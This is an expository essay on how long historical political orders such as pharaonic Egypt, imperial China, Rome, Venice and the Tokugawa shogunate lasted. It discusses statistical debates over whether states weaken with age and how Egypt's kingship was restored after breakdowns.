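# Long-lived political orders in history and what made them endure or fail

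## What a political order is and what counts as its survival

A political order is a set of institutions and rules about who may rule and how that outlasts the people who hold its offices. Examples include the Chinese emperorship, the Egyptian kingship and the Venetian republic. Political orders have lasted anywhere from a decade or two to, by some counts, more than two thousand years. Historians, archaeologists and political scientists have long argued about why some last longer than others, and their explanations draw on climate, geography, taxation, war, rivalry among the powerful and the difficulty of replacing a dead ruler. Writers on civilization after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do, cite such cases both for and against the possibility of lasting stability.

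Any figure for how long a political order lasted depends on how the order is defined. Luke Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, defines a state as a set of centralized institutions that impose rules on the people of a bounded territory and take resources from them by coercion. To keep the definition broad, Kemp rejects Max Weber's test of a monopoly on violence and treats statehood as a matter of degree, so both pharaonic Egypt and the modern United States qualify.

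A regime is the particular group or constitutional arrangement in power within an order, such as one dynasty. A dynasty usually means a ruling family, but the archaeologist Guy Middleton (2017), in *Introducing Collapse*, warns that historians of China, Egypt and Mesopotamia often apply the word to what were separate and rival states. A civilization is wider than any of these. Middleton follows George Cowgill and Norman Yoffee in reserving the term for the cultural tradition around a state, meaning its literature, customs and languages. Mesopotamia's cultural tradition lasted for centuries after Persians and then Macedonians took over the region's government, and the cuneiform script may have survived until the third century CE.

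### Five long-lived cases

Kings ruled a united Egypt from about 3100 BCE, and the kingship lasted until 30 BCE, when the future Roman emperor Augustus annexed the country after the death of Cleopatra VII. Historians sort some thirty dynasties into an Old, a Middle and a New Kingdom, with "intermediate periods" in which rival rulers held different parts of the Nile valley. After each division a new line of kings reunited the country and took up the old titles and cults. Several of the later lines were foreign, including the last, the Macedonian Ptolemies.

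In China, the king of Qin finished conquering his rivals in 221 BCE and took a new title, *huangdi* ("emperor"). His dynasty fell within a generation, but later ones kept the title and the practice of governing through appointed officials. Long periods of division interrupted the sequence, the longest from the fall of the Han dynasty in 220 CE to 589, with one short reunification in between. The last emperor, aged six, abdicated in February 1912.

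Rome was a republic under a senate and annually elected magistrates until civil war left one man in control. In 27 BCE the Senate gave him the name Augustus, and emperors ruled from then on, though Rome never settled on a rule for succession. After 395 CE the empire had separate western and eastern courts. An army officer, Odoacer, deposed the emperor in Italy in 476. The eastern empire, which modern historians call Byzantine, survived at Constantinople until the Ottomans took the city in 1453.

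Venice, a city in a lagoon at the head of the Adriatic, was a republic under an elected head of state, the doge. From 1297 its Great Council, the assembly that chose the city's officials, restricted membership to certain families, a step historians call the closure. Those families governed the city for five centuries, and in time they also governed a large territory on the mainland and overseas. In May 1797, with Napoleon's army at the edge of the lagoon, the Great Council voted to dissolve the republic.

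Japan had emperors throughout Tokugawa rule, but they had almost no power. In 1603 the court gave Tokugawa Ieyasu the title of shogun, or supreme military commander, and his family governed from Edo, now Tokyo, for more than two and a half centuries. The shogunate let about 260 regional lords keep their own domains but supervised them closely. From the 1630s it forbade Japanese to leave the country and confined foreign trade to a few channels. In 1868 its opponents overthrew it in the emperor's name.

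The table gives two or three lifespans for each case. There was no year zero, so a span that crosses from BCE to CE is one year shorter than the sum of its two dates.

| Case | What one counts | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Imperial institution, including periods of division | 221 BCE–1912 | 2,132 |
| | Han dynasty | 202 BCE–220 CE | 421 |
| | Qin dynasty | 221–206 BCE | 15 |
| Egypt | Kingship, including periods of division | about 3100–30 BCE | about 3,070 |
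| | Old Kingdom | about 2690–2180 BCE | about 500 |
| | New Kingdom | about 1550–1070 BCE | about 480 |
| Rome | Augustus to the end of the western court | 27 BCE–476 CE | 502 |
| | Augustus to the fall of Constantinople | 27 BCE–1453 | 1,479 |
| Venice | City, from its founding (traditional date) | 421–1797 | 1,376 |
| | Republic, from the first well-attested doge | about 726–1797 | about 1,070 |
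| | Republic, from the closure of the Great Council | 1297–1797 | 500 |
| Japan | Tokugawa shogunate | 1603–1868 | 265 |
| | Imperial house (traditional date) | 660 BCE–present | about 2,685 |
| | Imperial house, from reliable records | about 540–present | about 1,490 |

The two traditional dates are legends. Later chroniclers dated the founding of Venice to 421, and the year 660 BCE comes from an eighth-century Japanese chronicle's account of a first emperor, Jimmu, for whom there is no contemporary evidence. The early Egyptian dates are estimates that could be off by a century or so.

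Even the better-documented entries involve choices. Middleton dates the Qin from 221 to 210 BCE, the year its founder died, while an NZCity report on Kemp's figures gives it the full 15 years. A usurper held the Han throne from 9 to 23 CE, so many historians count two Han dynasties of about 200 years each. Whether the Han counts as one dynasty or two affects general claims. A Washington State University summary of research on the ageing of states puts the upper limit for Chinese dynasties at around 300 years, which fits the Han only if it is split.

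Whether China had a single order for 2,132 years is open to dispute. Middleton regards the dynasties as many different entities and doubts that it helps to see them as successive versions of the same thing. But he also describes principles, including the "mandate of heaven" and "all under heaven", that rulers of quite different origins adopted in turn. The rules about who may rule therefore persisted, so the figure is defensible for the order, although no single state lasted nearly as long and the period includes centuries when nobody governed the whole country. The Japanese figure needs a different caution, because for much of that time the imperial house reigned without governing, and ambitious men have little reason to abolish a powerless throne.

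### Dating an end

Anyone who compares hundreds of states needs a rule for when one has ended, an event that researchers call termination. Kemp's dataset, MOROS (short for Mortality of States), holds start and end dates for more than 440 states between 3100 BCE and 2021, and recent statistical work on whether states weaken with age relies on it. Kemp applied four criteria for statehood:

- an apparatus formally capable of imposing rules
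- authority that could function without the ruler's personal charisma
- continuous rule over territory beyond a single city
- the degree of agreement among experts that the polity was a state

He left out city-states, along with thirty polities whose statehood was unclear or whose dates were too uncertain. The "Venetian Empire" is among the thirty. Statistics from MOROS therefore provide no direct evidence about Venice, one of the most durable republics on record.

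In MOROS, a state's end date is the approximate point at which specialists think its form, function or sovereignty changed significantly. There is no numerical threshold for that change. Where specialists disagree, Kemp enters the lowest and highest credible estimates. A single year can stand for decades of change, as 1177 BCE does for the breakdown of the Bronze Age states of the eastern Mediterranean. Kemp concedes that specialists seldom define what they mean by an end, so different entries may rest on different standards.

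CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, describes a stricter "minimalist" dataset in which a state ends only when it loses its sovereignty and political independence for more than 25 years, roughly a generation. The larger "maximalist" dataset keeps the conventional dates, and CSER advises users to run any analysis on every version. Kemp's chapter describes only the conventional dates and lists stricter coding as a next step, so a given MOROS figure may not follow the 25-year rule.

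Taken literally, that rule changes most of the end dates in the table, though Venice's is still 1797. Under it, Egypt ended in 525 BCE at the latest, when Persia conquered it and began 121 years of rule, although pharaohs went on reigning for almost five more centuries. The Byzantine Empire ended in 1204, when Crusaders took Constantinople, unless the court in exile at Nicaea, which retook the city in 1261, counts as the same state.

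The 25-year rule has the opposite effect for China and Japan. It does not count the revolution that removed the Chinese emperor or the overthrow of the shogunate as an end, because each replaced a government but left the country independent. (The result for China changes again if Mongol rule from 1279 to 1368 counts as foreign occupation.) The rule is consistent, but it measures independence, and a country can stay independent while its old order disappears. China's imperial order, for example, ended in 1912, and two attempts to revive the throne, in 1915–16 and 1917, failed within months.

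### Collapse, conquest, change of dynasty and transformation

An end date alone doesn't show how a political order ended. CSER plans to code each termination in MOROS as a collapse, a conquest, a dynastic shift or a transformation, but actual cases are often hard to classify.

Collapse has the most definitions. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter, whose 1988 book Middleton considers probably still the most cited on the subject, defines it as a rapid, significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. The loss must take no more than a few decades. The society must also have been at that level, or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations, so Tainter excludes the empire of Charlemagne and his heirs as a failed attempt at empire building. Jared Diamond's 2005 bestseller *Collapse* gave more weight to population, defining collapse as a drastic fall in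 population or complexity over a considerable area and for a long time. Middleton replies that archaeologists and historians seldom use the demographic sense, and that the states of medieval Europe survived the Black Death, which killed perhaps half their people. Tainter's definition fits political orders better.

The end of Egypt's Old Kingdom is still hard to classify. The unified state disappeared and kings stopped building large monuments, which looks like collapse by Tainter's definition. Yet Andrew Lawler, in *Collapse?*, quotes the Egyptologist Miroslav Bárta, who insists "There was no collapse", since copper still arrived from abroad and the idea of kingship remained in use. Anderson (2020), in *Review of Understanding Collapse*, accepts that the kingdom fell apart amid dynastic disorder, but also that Egyptian civilization went on with little change until the country reunited.

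Conquest by an outside power can be hard to distinguish from a change of dynasty. The Manchus had their own state beyond China's northeastern frontier before they entered Beijing in 1644, and by Middleton's account they took around a century to bring their eventual territory under one government. But they ruled as Chinese emperors, under the dynastic name Qing, and kept the Ming dynasty's offices and examinations. The traditional list of dynasties counts the Qing as the Ming's successor, though a Ming loyalist would have called the change a conquest.

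Historians sometimes begin a new dynasty even though the same family keeps the throne. Ahmose I, who founded Egypt's Eighteenth Dynasty around 1550 BCE, belonged to the same family as the kings of the Seventeenth. Historians start the Eighteenth with him because he drove out the Hyksos, foreign rulers of the north, and reunited the country.

In a transformation, the constitution changes but the state continues. Augustus kept the Senate and the consuls and claimed to have restored the republic, while he held command of most of the army. Kemp uses Rome's change from Republic to Empire as an example of what can count as an end in MOROS. His figures, as reported by NZCity, also list the Byzantine Empire separately, with a lifespan of about 1,000 years, so Rome counts as at least three states. Kemp writes in his later book, quoted in The Tyee (2025), that all states throughout history have eventually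 ended, but this implies less about how fragile institutions are when more kinds of change count as an end.

### What carried on afterwards

Many archaeologists think the word "collapse" is misleading even where a state clearly fell. In Middleton's view, particular Roman and Maya regimes collapsed and social systems and beliefs changed around them, but the civilizations did not collapse. In *That Old Devil Called Collapse*, Middleton points out that perhaps seven million Maya people live in the lands of their ancestors today. The losses were most visible among the elite (the officials, nobles and others whose cooperation a ruler needs) and in some respects smallest among the farmers who made up most of the population. Kemp told NZCity that skeletons suggest people in Latin Europe became taller and healthier after the fall of Rome.

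McAnany and Yoffee (2010), in *Why We Question Collapse and Study Human Resilience, Ecological Vulnerability*, prefer the term "resilience", the ability of a system to absorb disturbance and keep its basic structure and functions. They argue that political change can be quick and episodic while kinship and belief change slowly, and that it is rare for a whole social order and its people to disappear together. Middleton (2024), in *Collapse Studies in Archaeology from 2012 to 2023*, finds that apocalyptic accounts have since become less acceptable in the field.

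There is also evidence of real suffering. An article in Aeon quotes an inscription from about 2120 BCE on the life of Ankhtifi, a governor in southern Egypt, which says that all of Upper Egypt was dying of hunger and people ate their own children. Such inscriptions praised governors for feeding their districts, so this one probably exaggerates. The same article holds that most endings were slow and mild. But even Middleton grants that when a state broke up, fighting could harm people far from any court by reducing farming and trade. Sharratt (2023), reviewing research on the Americas, agrees that the evidence contradicts stories of apocalypse but thinks that overemphasizing continuity hides how varied the aftermaths were.

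The continuity argument seems strongest against claims that a civilization ended and much weaker against claims that a political order did. A farmer on the Nile may have lived much as before after the Old Kingdom fell, but for a century or more no king could tax or command the whole valley. The order lasted beyond that point only because later rulers rebuilt it in recognizably the same form, which historians of such recoveries call restoration.

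## How long states have lasted and whether they weaken with age

Political orders had to be restored because individual states kept ending. Researchers have studied whether old states were more likely to end than young ones by using survival analysis, a set of methods that actuaries apply to human deaths and engineers to mechanical failures.

### Survival curves and hazard rates

A survival curve, S(t), gives the share of states that last at least t years. It starts at 100% and never rises. The hazard rate is the chance that a state ends in the next year, given that it has lasted until now. Either can be calculated from the other, but the hazard rate shows more directly whether a state's risk of ending changes with age.

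A state ages, in the statistical sense, if its hazard rises as it gets older. Harper, in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, uses animals to illustrate the three basic hazard patterns. Humans have a rising hazard. An adult's risk of death doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University, which is why so few people live past 100. House sparrows have a roughly constant hazard, since they die at about the same rate whatever their age. Clams have a falling hazard, because nearly all of them die very young and the few survivors can live a long time.

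If the hazard is constant, the survival curve is

S(t) = exp(−t/m)

where m is the mean lifespan and the yearly hazard is 1/m. With a mean of 220 years, the hazard is about 0.45% a year. Half of all states end within 152 years and about 10% reach 500. The share that reaches 1,000 years is exp(−1000/220), or about 1.1%, which is 3 or 4 states out of 324. So a handful of thousand-year states is what luck alone would produce, and their existence doesn't show that they had any special strength. The result is sensitive to the mean, though. With a mean of 326 years, about 15 states out of 324 would reach 1,000.

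Statisticians call this distribution memoryless. A state that has already lasted 500 years has the same chance of surviving another century as one founded last year (63%, if the mean lifespan is 220 years).

### The case for constant risk

In the late 1970s the political scientist Rein Taagepera published charts of how the territory of large empires grew and shrank. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, took lifespans from this work and found that they fitted a memoryless exponential distribution. The sample was 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, with a mean of about 220 years, according to Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*. (Kemp gives the number of empires as 42.)

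Ciliberti repeated the test on a database of 168 empires that runs from the third millennium BCE to the twentieth century. The mean lifespan was 298 years and the median 210. An exponential distribution with that mean would have a median of 207, so the match is close. The fit also held up in a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the data and a theoretical curve. Harper reached the same conclusion from 87 agrarian civilizations between 3000 BCE and 1000 CE, with a constant hazard of 0.35% a year. (Harper's stated half-life of 82 years must be a slip, since that hazard implies 198.)

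These averages differ partly because they come from different lists of states. *Goliath's curse*, Open Forum's review of Kemp's 2025 book, reports his average for all states as about 326 years. CSER also keeps a list of 59 empires that exceeded a million square kilometres, since the largest states may have survived at a different rate. A few very old states also pull the mean well above the median, so someone who says that a typical state lasts 200 years and someone who says 300 may be describing the same data.

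Ciliberti and Harper both use the "Red Queen" effect to explain why an empire's risk of ending stays constant as it ages. The biologist Leigh Van Valen named the effect after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place. A species' chance of extinction stays about the same because its competitors adapt as it does. Similarly, an old empire has had time to learn from its mistakes, but its rivals learn too.

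Anders Sandberg concluded in a 2023 book chapter that societies collapse because of bad luck rather than ageing. *Statistical Nature of Civilizational Threats*, an unpublished draft by another writer, reports that Sandberg confirmed Arbesman's result on several other datasets. By Harper's account, however, Sandberg allows that risk can increase with time, because a society may make its surroundings more dangerous. If a state exhausts its soil over two centuries, for example, its risk of collapse rises with age, and a statistician looking only at lifespans would call that ageing.

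A good exponential fit is also weaker evidence of a constant hazard than it looks, especially with 41 cases. If the 41 empires had a constant hazard and lasted 220 years on average, about 15 would have ended in their first century and 9 or 10 in their second. Rates based on so few events are very imprecise, so a statistical test might well miss a doubling of the hazard between the first century and the second. With 324 states, about 75 would end in the second century, enough to detect a much smaller change.

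Ciliberti's larger sample helps, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is relatively poor at detecting ageing. Nikitin (2018), in *A Survey of Tests for Exponentiality with Application to Historic Data*, compared the theoretical efficiency of six tests. The Moran test was the most efficient at detecting one common form of ageing, and a test of the Kolmogorov type needs roughly one and a half times as many cases to do as well. Ciliberti also used the same data to set the mean of the comparison curve, which makes the ordinary version of the test too lenient, and mentions no correction for this. Ciliberti does acknowledge in a footnote that a high p-value can't prove the distribution is exponential.

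### The case for ageing

The main evidence that states weaken with age comes from Scheffer, van Nes, Kemp and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*. They analysed 324 premodern states from MOROS and checked the result against 291 polities from Seshat, a databank of past societies. In both datasets, a state's risk of ending started low, rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off. They call the model that best fitted this pattern "saturating risk".

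States age only in a limited way. A passage quoted in Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) describes this ageing as a benefit of youth that fades. After that, a state's risk of ending stays high but steady, whereas a person's risk of dying keeps doubling. Scheffer and colleagues point out in the summary of *The vulnerability of aging states* that no state could have lasted for millennia if its risk had kept rising as a person's does.

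The finding contradicts Arbesman's less directly than it first appears to. Nikitin reproduces several of Arbesman's entries, which give each empire a date of "adulthood" and a duration. The Visigoths have an adulthood date of 470 and a duration of 240 years, which ends in 710, about when Arab and Berber armies conquered their kingdom in Spain. But they had ruled a kingdom in Gaul since 418. Arbesman therefore seems to measure duration from when an empire was already large. If so, the data leave out much of the period in which Scheffer and colleagues found the risk rising.

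Two other findings offer weak evidence of ageing. In a popular article that Resilience summarizes, Kemp and colleagues report that the Pueblo maize farmers of what is now the southwestern United States suffered crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and recovered more slowly each time. Slower recovery is a common warning sign that a system is losing resilience. However, this is a short series from one region, and most archaeologists don't class these societies as states.

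Ciliberti estimated the size of each empire by counting the modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted more than three centuries usually shrank during the last fifth of their lives, while shorter-lived ones stayed near their maximum size until they fell. These long declines would be evidence of ageing only if old empires were more likely than young ones to begin declining. Ciliberti's curves can't show this because they track each empire by the fraction of its life that had passed rather than its age in years.

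### Missing states

Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, challenges the 2023 result, asking whether young states appear safe only because the ones that died young are missing from the record. A state that fell within a few years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find. Historians may also classify it as a revolt or an interregnum, as they tend to do with England's eleven years as a republic. Seshat's compilers mostly sampled history at 100-year intervals, so they could easily miss a state that rose and fell between two sampling dates.

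Wand's model assumes that every state faces the same constant hazard, λ_s, and that the chance of a state entering the dataset grows with its lifespan t. The distribution of recorded lifespans is then proportional to

exp(−λ_s t) × [1 − exp(−λ_p t)]

where λ_p sets how quickly the chance of inclusion approaches 100%. An illustration shows what this does to the apparent hazard. Suppose that the true mean lifespan is 200 years, so that the true hazard is always 0.5%, and that λ_p is also 1/200. Half of all states would be missing, and the mean among the recorded ones would be 300 years. Anyone who calculated the hazard from the records alone would find it at zero for new states, 0.28% at age 100, 0.39% at 200 and 0.46% at 400. That is the same kind of rise and plateau that Scheffer and colleagues found, and no state in the example has aged at all.

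The two models fit the MOROS data about equally well. Wand compared them with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard score for how well a model fits, and saturating risk came out ahead by 1.1 points. Because both models have two parameters, this means the data are about 1.7 times as probable under saturating risk, which is a negligible difference. Saturating risk had a somewhat larger lead in the Seshat data. Wand presents the exercise as a warning about data and says it does not refute the 2023 paper, which had acknowledged a bias against poorly documented regions.

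If Wand is right, the early rise should shrink or disappear where the record of short-lived states is good. China is a good test because its historians recorded even very brief dynasties. Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2012), in *Collective Weibull behavior of social atoms*, fitted a Weibull distribution to the lengths of 31 Chinese dynasties, six of which had lasted 16 years or less. The distribution's "shape" parameter, which equals 1 when the hazard is constant and exceeds 1 when it rises, was 0.999. A constant hazard also fits Ciliberti's database well, and that database includes several entities that lasted only a few years, such as Queen Zenobia's Palmyra and the Korean Empire.

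For 28 Egyptian dynasties, by contrast, Chen and colleagues estimated a shape of 1.423, which means the hazard rises by about a third each time a dynasty's age doubles. With so few cases, the usual margin of error reaches down almost to 1, which would mean a constant hazard. Brief dynasties are also much more poorly recorded in Egypt than in China, so the result could come from ageing or from gaps in the record.

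Scheffer and colleagues read the Chinese evidence differently. Chi Xu, a co-author, told Washington State University that the limit of about 300 years on Chinese dynasties may reflect a global pattern of ageing. But a constant risk of collapse could produce much the same limit. The dynasties in Chen and colleagues' list, which splits the Han in two, lasted 98 years on average, and the longest, the Qing, lasted 295. With that average and no ageing, there would still be about a 23% chance that none of the 31 reached 300 years.

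Some short-lived dynasties also give reason to doubt that young states were safe. The Qin, who first united China as an empire, fell after 15 years, and the Sui, who reunited it eight centuries later, fell after 37. Neither seems to have secured the loyalty of the people it conquered. One MOROS criterion for statehood is that authority must work without the ruler's personal charisma. This could exclude polities that died with their founders, which would make the measured risk at young ages too low.

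### Uncertain dates and arbitrary ends

Random errors in dating probably matter little. Chen and colleagues added 10% noise to their figures 500 times, and the average shape parameters hardly changed. Systematic errors are more serious because they bias many lifespans in the same direction.

Rounding is one reason states can appear more likely to fail as they age. The entries Nikitin reproduces give durations in tenths of a century, which is precise enough for Rome but crude for a steppe empire listed at 0.3. When historians know only the centuries in which a state began and ended, the recorded lifespans bunch at multiples of 100 years. The hazard then appears to jump at those ages and drop between them, and a smooth curve drawn through the points can show a rise that never happened.

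The choice of endpoints can make a larger difference. Arbesman gives Elam, a kingdom in southwestern Iran, 1,000 years, while Ciliberti's database gives it about 2,000. Kemp left it out of MOROS. Arbesman gives the Parthians 700 years, although they ruled Iran for only about 470, so his figure seems to include the Sasanian dynasty that overthrew them. Ciliberti's database treats the Roman Empire as a single entity but counts each Chinese dynasty separately. Dividing Rome by dynasty too would produce several short lifespans instead of one long one.

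Historians often end a period at a visible crisis, and they seldom let one run for a thousand years. If this habit is widespread, some long lifespans in the data are too short, and the risk at older ages looks higher than it was. The high and low estimates that MOROS gives for disputed dates can't correct this bias.

### What the plateau can hide

Even if the early rise and the plateau are both real, they describe groups of states, and an individual state may follow a different course. Demographers have long known this problem from human populations. They call an individual's risk of death relative to others in the population "frailty", a term that *Frailty or resilience?*, a study of health in medieval London, traces to James Vaupel and colleagues. Frail individuals die first, so the survivors are increasingly the robust ones. This selection lowers the average hazard even while every survivor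 is growing weaker.

Suppose that a state of average frailty starts with a hazard of 0.2% a year, which doubles every century without limit, and that frailty varies widely between states (a gamma distribution with a mean and variance of 1). Among states that survive to age t, a researcher would observe a hazard of h(t) / (1 + H(t)), where h(t) is the hazard of a state of average frailty and H(t) is the total hazard it has accumulated by that age.

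| Age in years | Hazard of a state of average frailty | Hazard observed among survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.20% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 0.31% |
| 200 | 0.8% | 0.43% |
| 400 | 3.2% | 0.60% |
| 600 | 12.8% | 0.67% |

In this example, the observed hazard rises and then levels off just below 0.7%, even though every state keeps ageing. A plateau could therefore appear whether states stop ageing after two centuries or never stop.

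Political systems differ in robustness. Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025), in *Who Rules?*, studied regimes between 1789 and 2020 and found that those with larger and more socially diverse coalitions of supporters lasted longer. In a simulation in *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022), fewer than 1% of full autocracies survived past 287 years, while the surviving share of full democracies took 1,450 years to fall that low. Both studies cover modern regimes, and the simulated lifespans are far longer than the period over which democracies have been observed. But if premodern states differed even half as much in robustness, their lifespans alone could not show what was happening inside any one of them.

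### Whether long survival predicts longer survival

Contrary to the ageing theory, a popular rule of thumb is that what has lasted long will probably last longer. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, traces one version, the "Lindy effect", to a 1964 remark by Albert Goldman about the comedians who gathered at Lindy's delicatessen in New York. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot formalized the idea, and Nassim Taleb extended it to things that don't naturally perish, including civilizations.

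The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a related formula in 1993 that needs no data on lifespans. Suppose that an observer comes across something at a random moment in its existence. There is a 95% chance that this moment falls within the middle 95% of its total lifespan. If only 2.5% of the lifespan has passed, the future will be 39 times as long as the past, and if 97.5% has passed, the future will be one thirty-ninth as long. So for a thing of age t,

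t/39 < remaining lifespan < 39t

with 95% confidence. Applied to a human species about 200,000 years old, this gives between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Roman objects that so wide a range is not very informative, and that the rapid changes of recent decades make it doubtful that the present is an ordinary moment in history.

Gott's reasoning also implies that something of age t has an even chance of lasting another t years, which amounts to a hazard of 1/t. For states, this formula overstates the risk to young ones and understates it for old ones. It gives a 10-year-old state a 50% chance of ending in the next 10 years, and a 500-year-old state a 50% chance of reaching 1,000. A constant hazard with Ciliberti's mean of 298 years puts these chances at 3% and 19%. Gott offered the formula for cases where age is the only thing known, but for states there are hundreds of past lifespans to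 consult.

A weaker version of the rule could still be true, because survival is evidence of robustness. If half of all new states faced a constant risk of ending and lasted 100 years on average, and the other half faced a lower constant risk and lasted 400, a new state would last 250 years on average. A state that had already lasted 200 years would last another 345 on average, because it would probably belong to the more robust half, even though it had not become stronger with age.

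The data show little sign that a state's risk of ending falls with age. Kemp mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties that found a power law, which would imply a falling risk, but Chen and colleagues found no fall in a longer list of Chinese dynasties. In Ciliberti's sample, a constant risk predicts about six empires lasting at least 1,000 years, close to the actual five. It predicts almost none lasting 2,000 years, but the sample has two, Elam and the Pandyan dynasty of southern India, and both are doubtful as single states. MOROS omits Elam because of doubts about its statehood, its dates or both, and the Pandyans spent long periods as subjects of their neighbours. For states more than two centuries old, the most defensible estimate is a roughly constant risk of around 0.3% to 0.5% a year.

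At such a rate, the longest political orders lasted too long to have been single states. With a mean of 298 years, a state would have about 1 chance in 1,300 of lasting as long as the Chinese imperial institution (2,132 years) and 1 in 30,000 of lasting as long as the Egyptian kingship (about 3,070). Both orders were successions of states with fairly ordinary lifespans. If an order has a probability p of being restored each time its current state ends, its mean lifespan is m/(1 − p), where m is the mean lifespan of a state, ignoring gaps between states. With m at 298 years, an order could reach a mean of 2,132 years without unusually durable states if it were restored after about 86% of breakdowns.

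## Recovery after breakdown: pharaonic Egypt and climatic shocks

A political order can last a long time either because it never breaks down or because people restore the same form of rule each time it does. Here, "robust" describes the first kind of order and "resilient" the second. McAnany and Yoffee use "resilient" more broadly, to include societies that absorb a shock without breaking down.

Egypt's political order can reasonably be said to have kept the same form whenever a single king ruled both the Nile valley and the delta, held the titles and temple duties of earlier kings, and taxed the country through his own officials. The title of king is not enough, since any ambitious governor could claim it. By this test, Egypt's order was resilient but not especially robust. It broke down three times before the Persian conquest of 525 BCE, and rival rulers divided the country for roughly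 a quarter of its history up to then.

### Three periods of unity and division

| Period of unity | Division that followed | Reunifier and his base |
|---|---|---|
| Old Kingdom, about 2690–2180 BCE | First Intermediate Period, about 140 years | Mentuhotep II, Thebes |
| Middle Kingdom, about 2040–1650 BCE | Second Intermediate Period, about 100 years | Ahmose I, Thebes |
| New Kingdom, about 1550–1070 BCE | Third Intermediate Period, about 400 years | Psamtik I, Sais |

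In *Collapse, environment, and society*, the geographer Butzer (2012) argues that collapse has many causes and is rarely abrupt. Recovery could also be slow. The Old Kingdom's last important king, Pepi II, died in about 2184 BCE after an improbably long reign. By Butzer's account, some twenty powerless kings followed within about two decades, and then provincial rulers fought over the country. A dynasty from Thebes, in the south, won that war, but its own vizier later took the throne as Amenemhet I and was himself assassinated. His successors still depended on the warlords of Middle Egypt. Only in about 1850 BCE, more than three centuries after Pepi's death, did a king abolish the office of provincial governor.

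The second breakdown began under a long series of kings with short reigns. The Hyksos, of Levantine origin, held the north, while the kingdom of Kush expanded from Nubia in the south, leaving Ahmose's Thebes between two rivals.

Accounts of prices and wages survive from the third breakdown, at the end of the New Kingdom. Grain prices began to rise in about 1170 BCE and eventually reached eight, and occasionally 24, times the standard price. In 1156 the royal tomb-builders went on strike because their rations had not arrived. The high priests of Amun, who controlled rich temples and an army, took over the south, and by about 1075 Ramesses XI was a figurehead living in the delta.

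Butzer finds no significant restoration after this until 664 BCE, when a dynasty from Sais in the delta began its rise. That date depends on excluding foreign rulers, since kings from Nubia had already ruled a united Egypt for about half a century, with full pharaonic titles and generous gifts to the temples. The Saites themselves were probably of Libyan descent. If restoration means a return to the same form of rule, regardless of who rules, the Nubians should count, and the third division lasted somewhat less than 400 years.

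### Why reunifiers chose kingship

The Egyptians used the word *maat* for truth, justice and the right order of the world. Their doctrine of kingship made the king responsible for upholding it by seeing to the temple rites, judging fairly and defeating enemies. A country with three kings was therefore disordered by definition, and a provincial ruler who won a civil war could readily justify governing all of it. He had no other model of government to consider, such as an assembly or a league of cities.

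Butzer infers from the "instructions" and "lamentations" associated with the First Intermediate Period that powerful groups still regarded reunification as part of the cosmic order. In the University of Texas at Austin's *It's Not the End of the World…*, he says more generally that people in a crisis "adapt by going back to a divine order". The texts are imperfect evidence. Few are authentic historical descriptions, and they became famous because young scribes copied them in Middle and New Kingdom schools. A dynasty that had won a civil war had good reason to teach its scribes that disunity caused suffering.

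Those clerks mattered because a new king could not tax without people who could write, measure fields and keep accounts. Recent excavation suggests that many of them never stopped working. Charles University's *Old Kingdom Collapse at 4.2 ka BP Reconsidered* (2025) collects conference abstracts. In one, Laure Pantalacci describes how the governors of Dakhla, an oasis in the western desert, kept their administration running from the Sixth Dynasty to the Eleventh despite a fire that destroyed their palace. In another, Richard Bussmann argues that provincial institutions became the basis of the Middle Kingdom, while later rulers adapted models from the fallen court.

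How closely the new kingship resembled the old is debatable. *Dynamics of Catastrophic Collapse and Recovery of Egyptian Civilization 2200-2000 BC* (2003) credits the recovery to capable provincial administrators, irrigation projects and the idea of justice, and describes the result as a new paradigm of kingship. This account still fits restoration in the sense used here, since the titles, duties and territory returned, but it means the new kingship was not an exact copy of the old.

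Temples preserved the form of kingship but weakened individual kings. From the Fourth Dynasty, the treasury paid priests in perpetuity to serve the cults of dead kings, and the farms that supported these cults were exempt from tax. Powerful courtiers later won the same exemption, until a significant part of the best land was untaxed. In the New Kingdom, the high priests became wealthy enough to replace the king in the south.

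Egypt's geography helped any ruler who tried to govern the whole country. Nearly everyone lived close to the Nile, where the current carried boats north and the prevailing wind carried them south. Officials could estimate the harvest, and so the tax, from the height of the summer flood. *Paleopathology of Human Tuberculosis and the Potential Role of Climate*, a medical review, calls this "river oasis" fundamental to the Egyptian state's persistence for several millennia.

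Butzer adds that Egyptian farming depended less on the state than Mesopotamian farming did. Egyptian farmers improved natural flood basins that filled every year and washed the salt out of the soil. If the state fell, they could still farm, though the land would support fewer people. Southern Mesopotamia depended on large artificial canals, and when a government stopped maintaining them, villagers took up herding beyond the reach of the tax collector. The population of its central plain fell by as much as 95% between the Sasanian period and 1258 CE. A ruler who reunified Egypt could therefore tax farmers who were still in their villages, whereas a ruler in Mesopotamia might first have to rebuild the canals.

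The deserts on either side of the valley limited invasion but did not prevent it. Egypt had been a kingdom for more than 1,400 years before the Hyksos became the first foreigners to rule a large part of it. Its neighbours later became much stronger. Assyrian armies reached Thebes in the seventh century BCE, and the Persian king Cambyses conquered the whole country in 525.

### Foreign kings and the pharaonic form

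Only one of these supports, the deserts, failed outright under foreign conquest. A conqueror could benefit from the river as much as a native king had. The doctrine of maat defined a king mainly by what he did, so a foreigner could be king if priests agreed to treat him as one.

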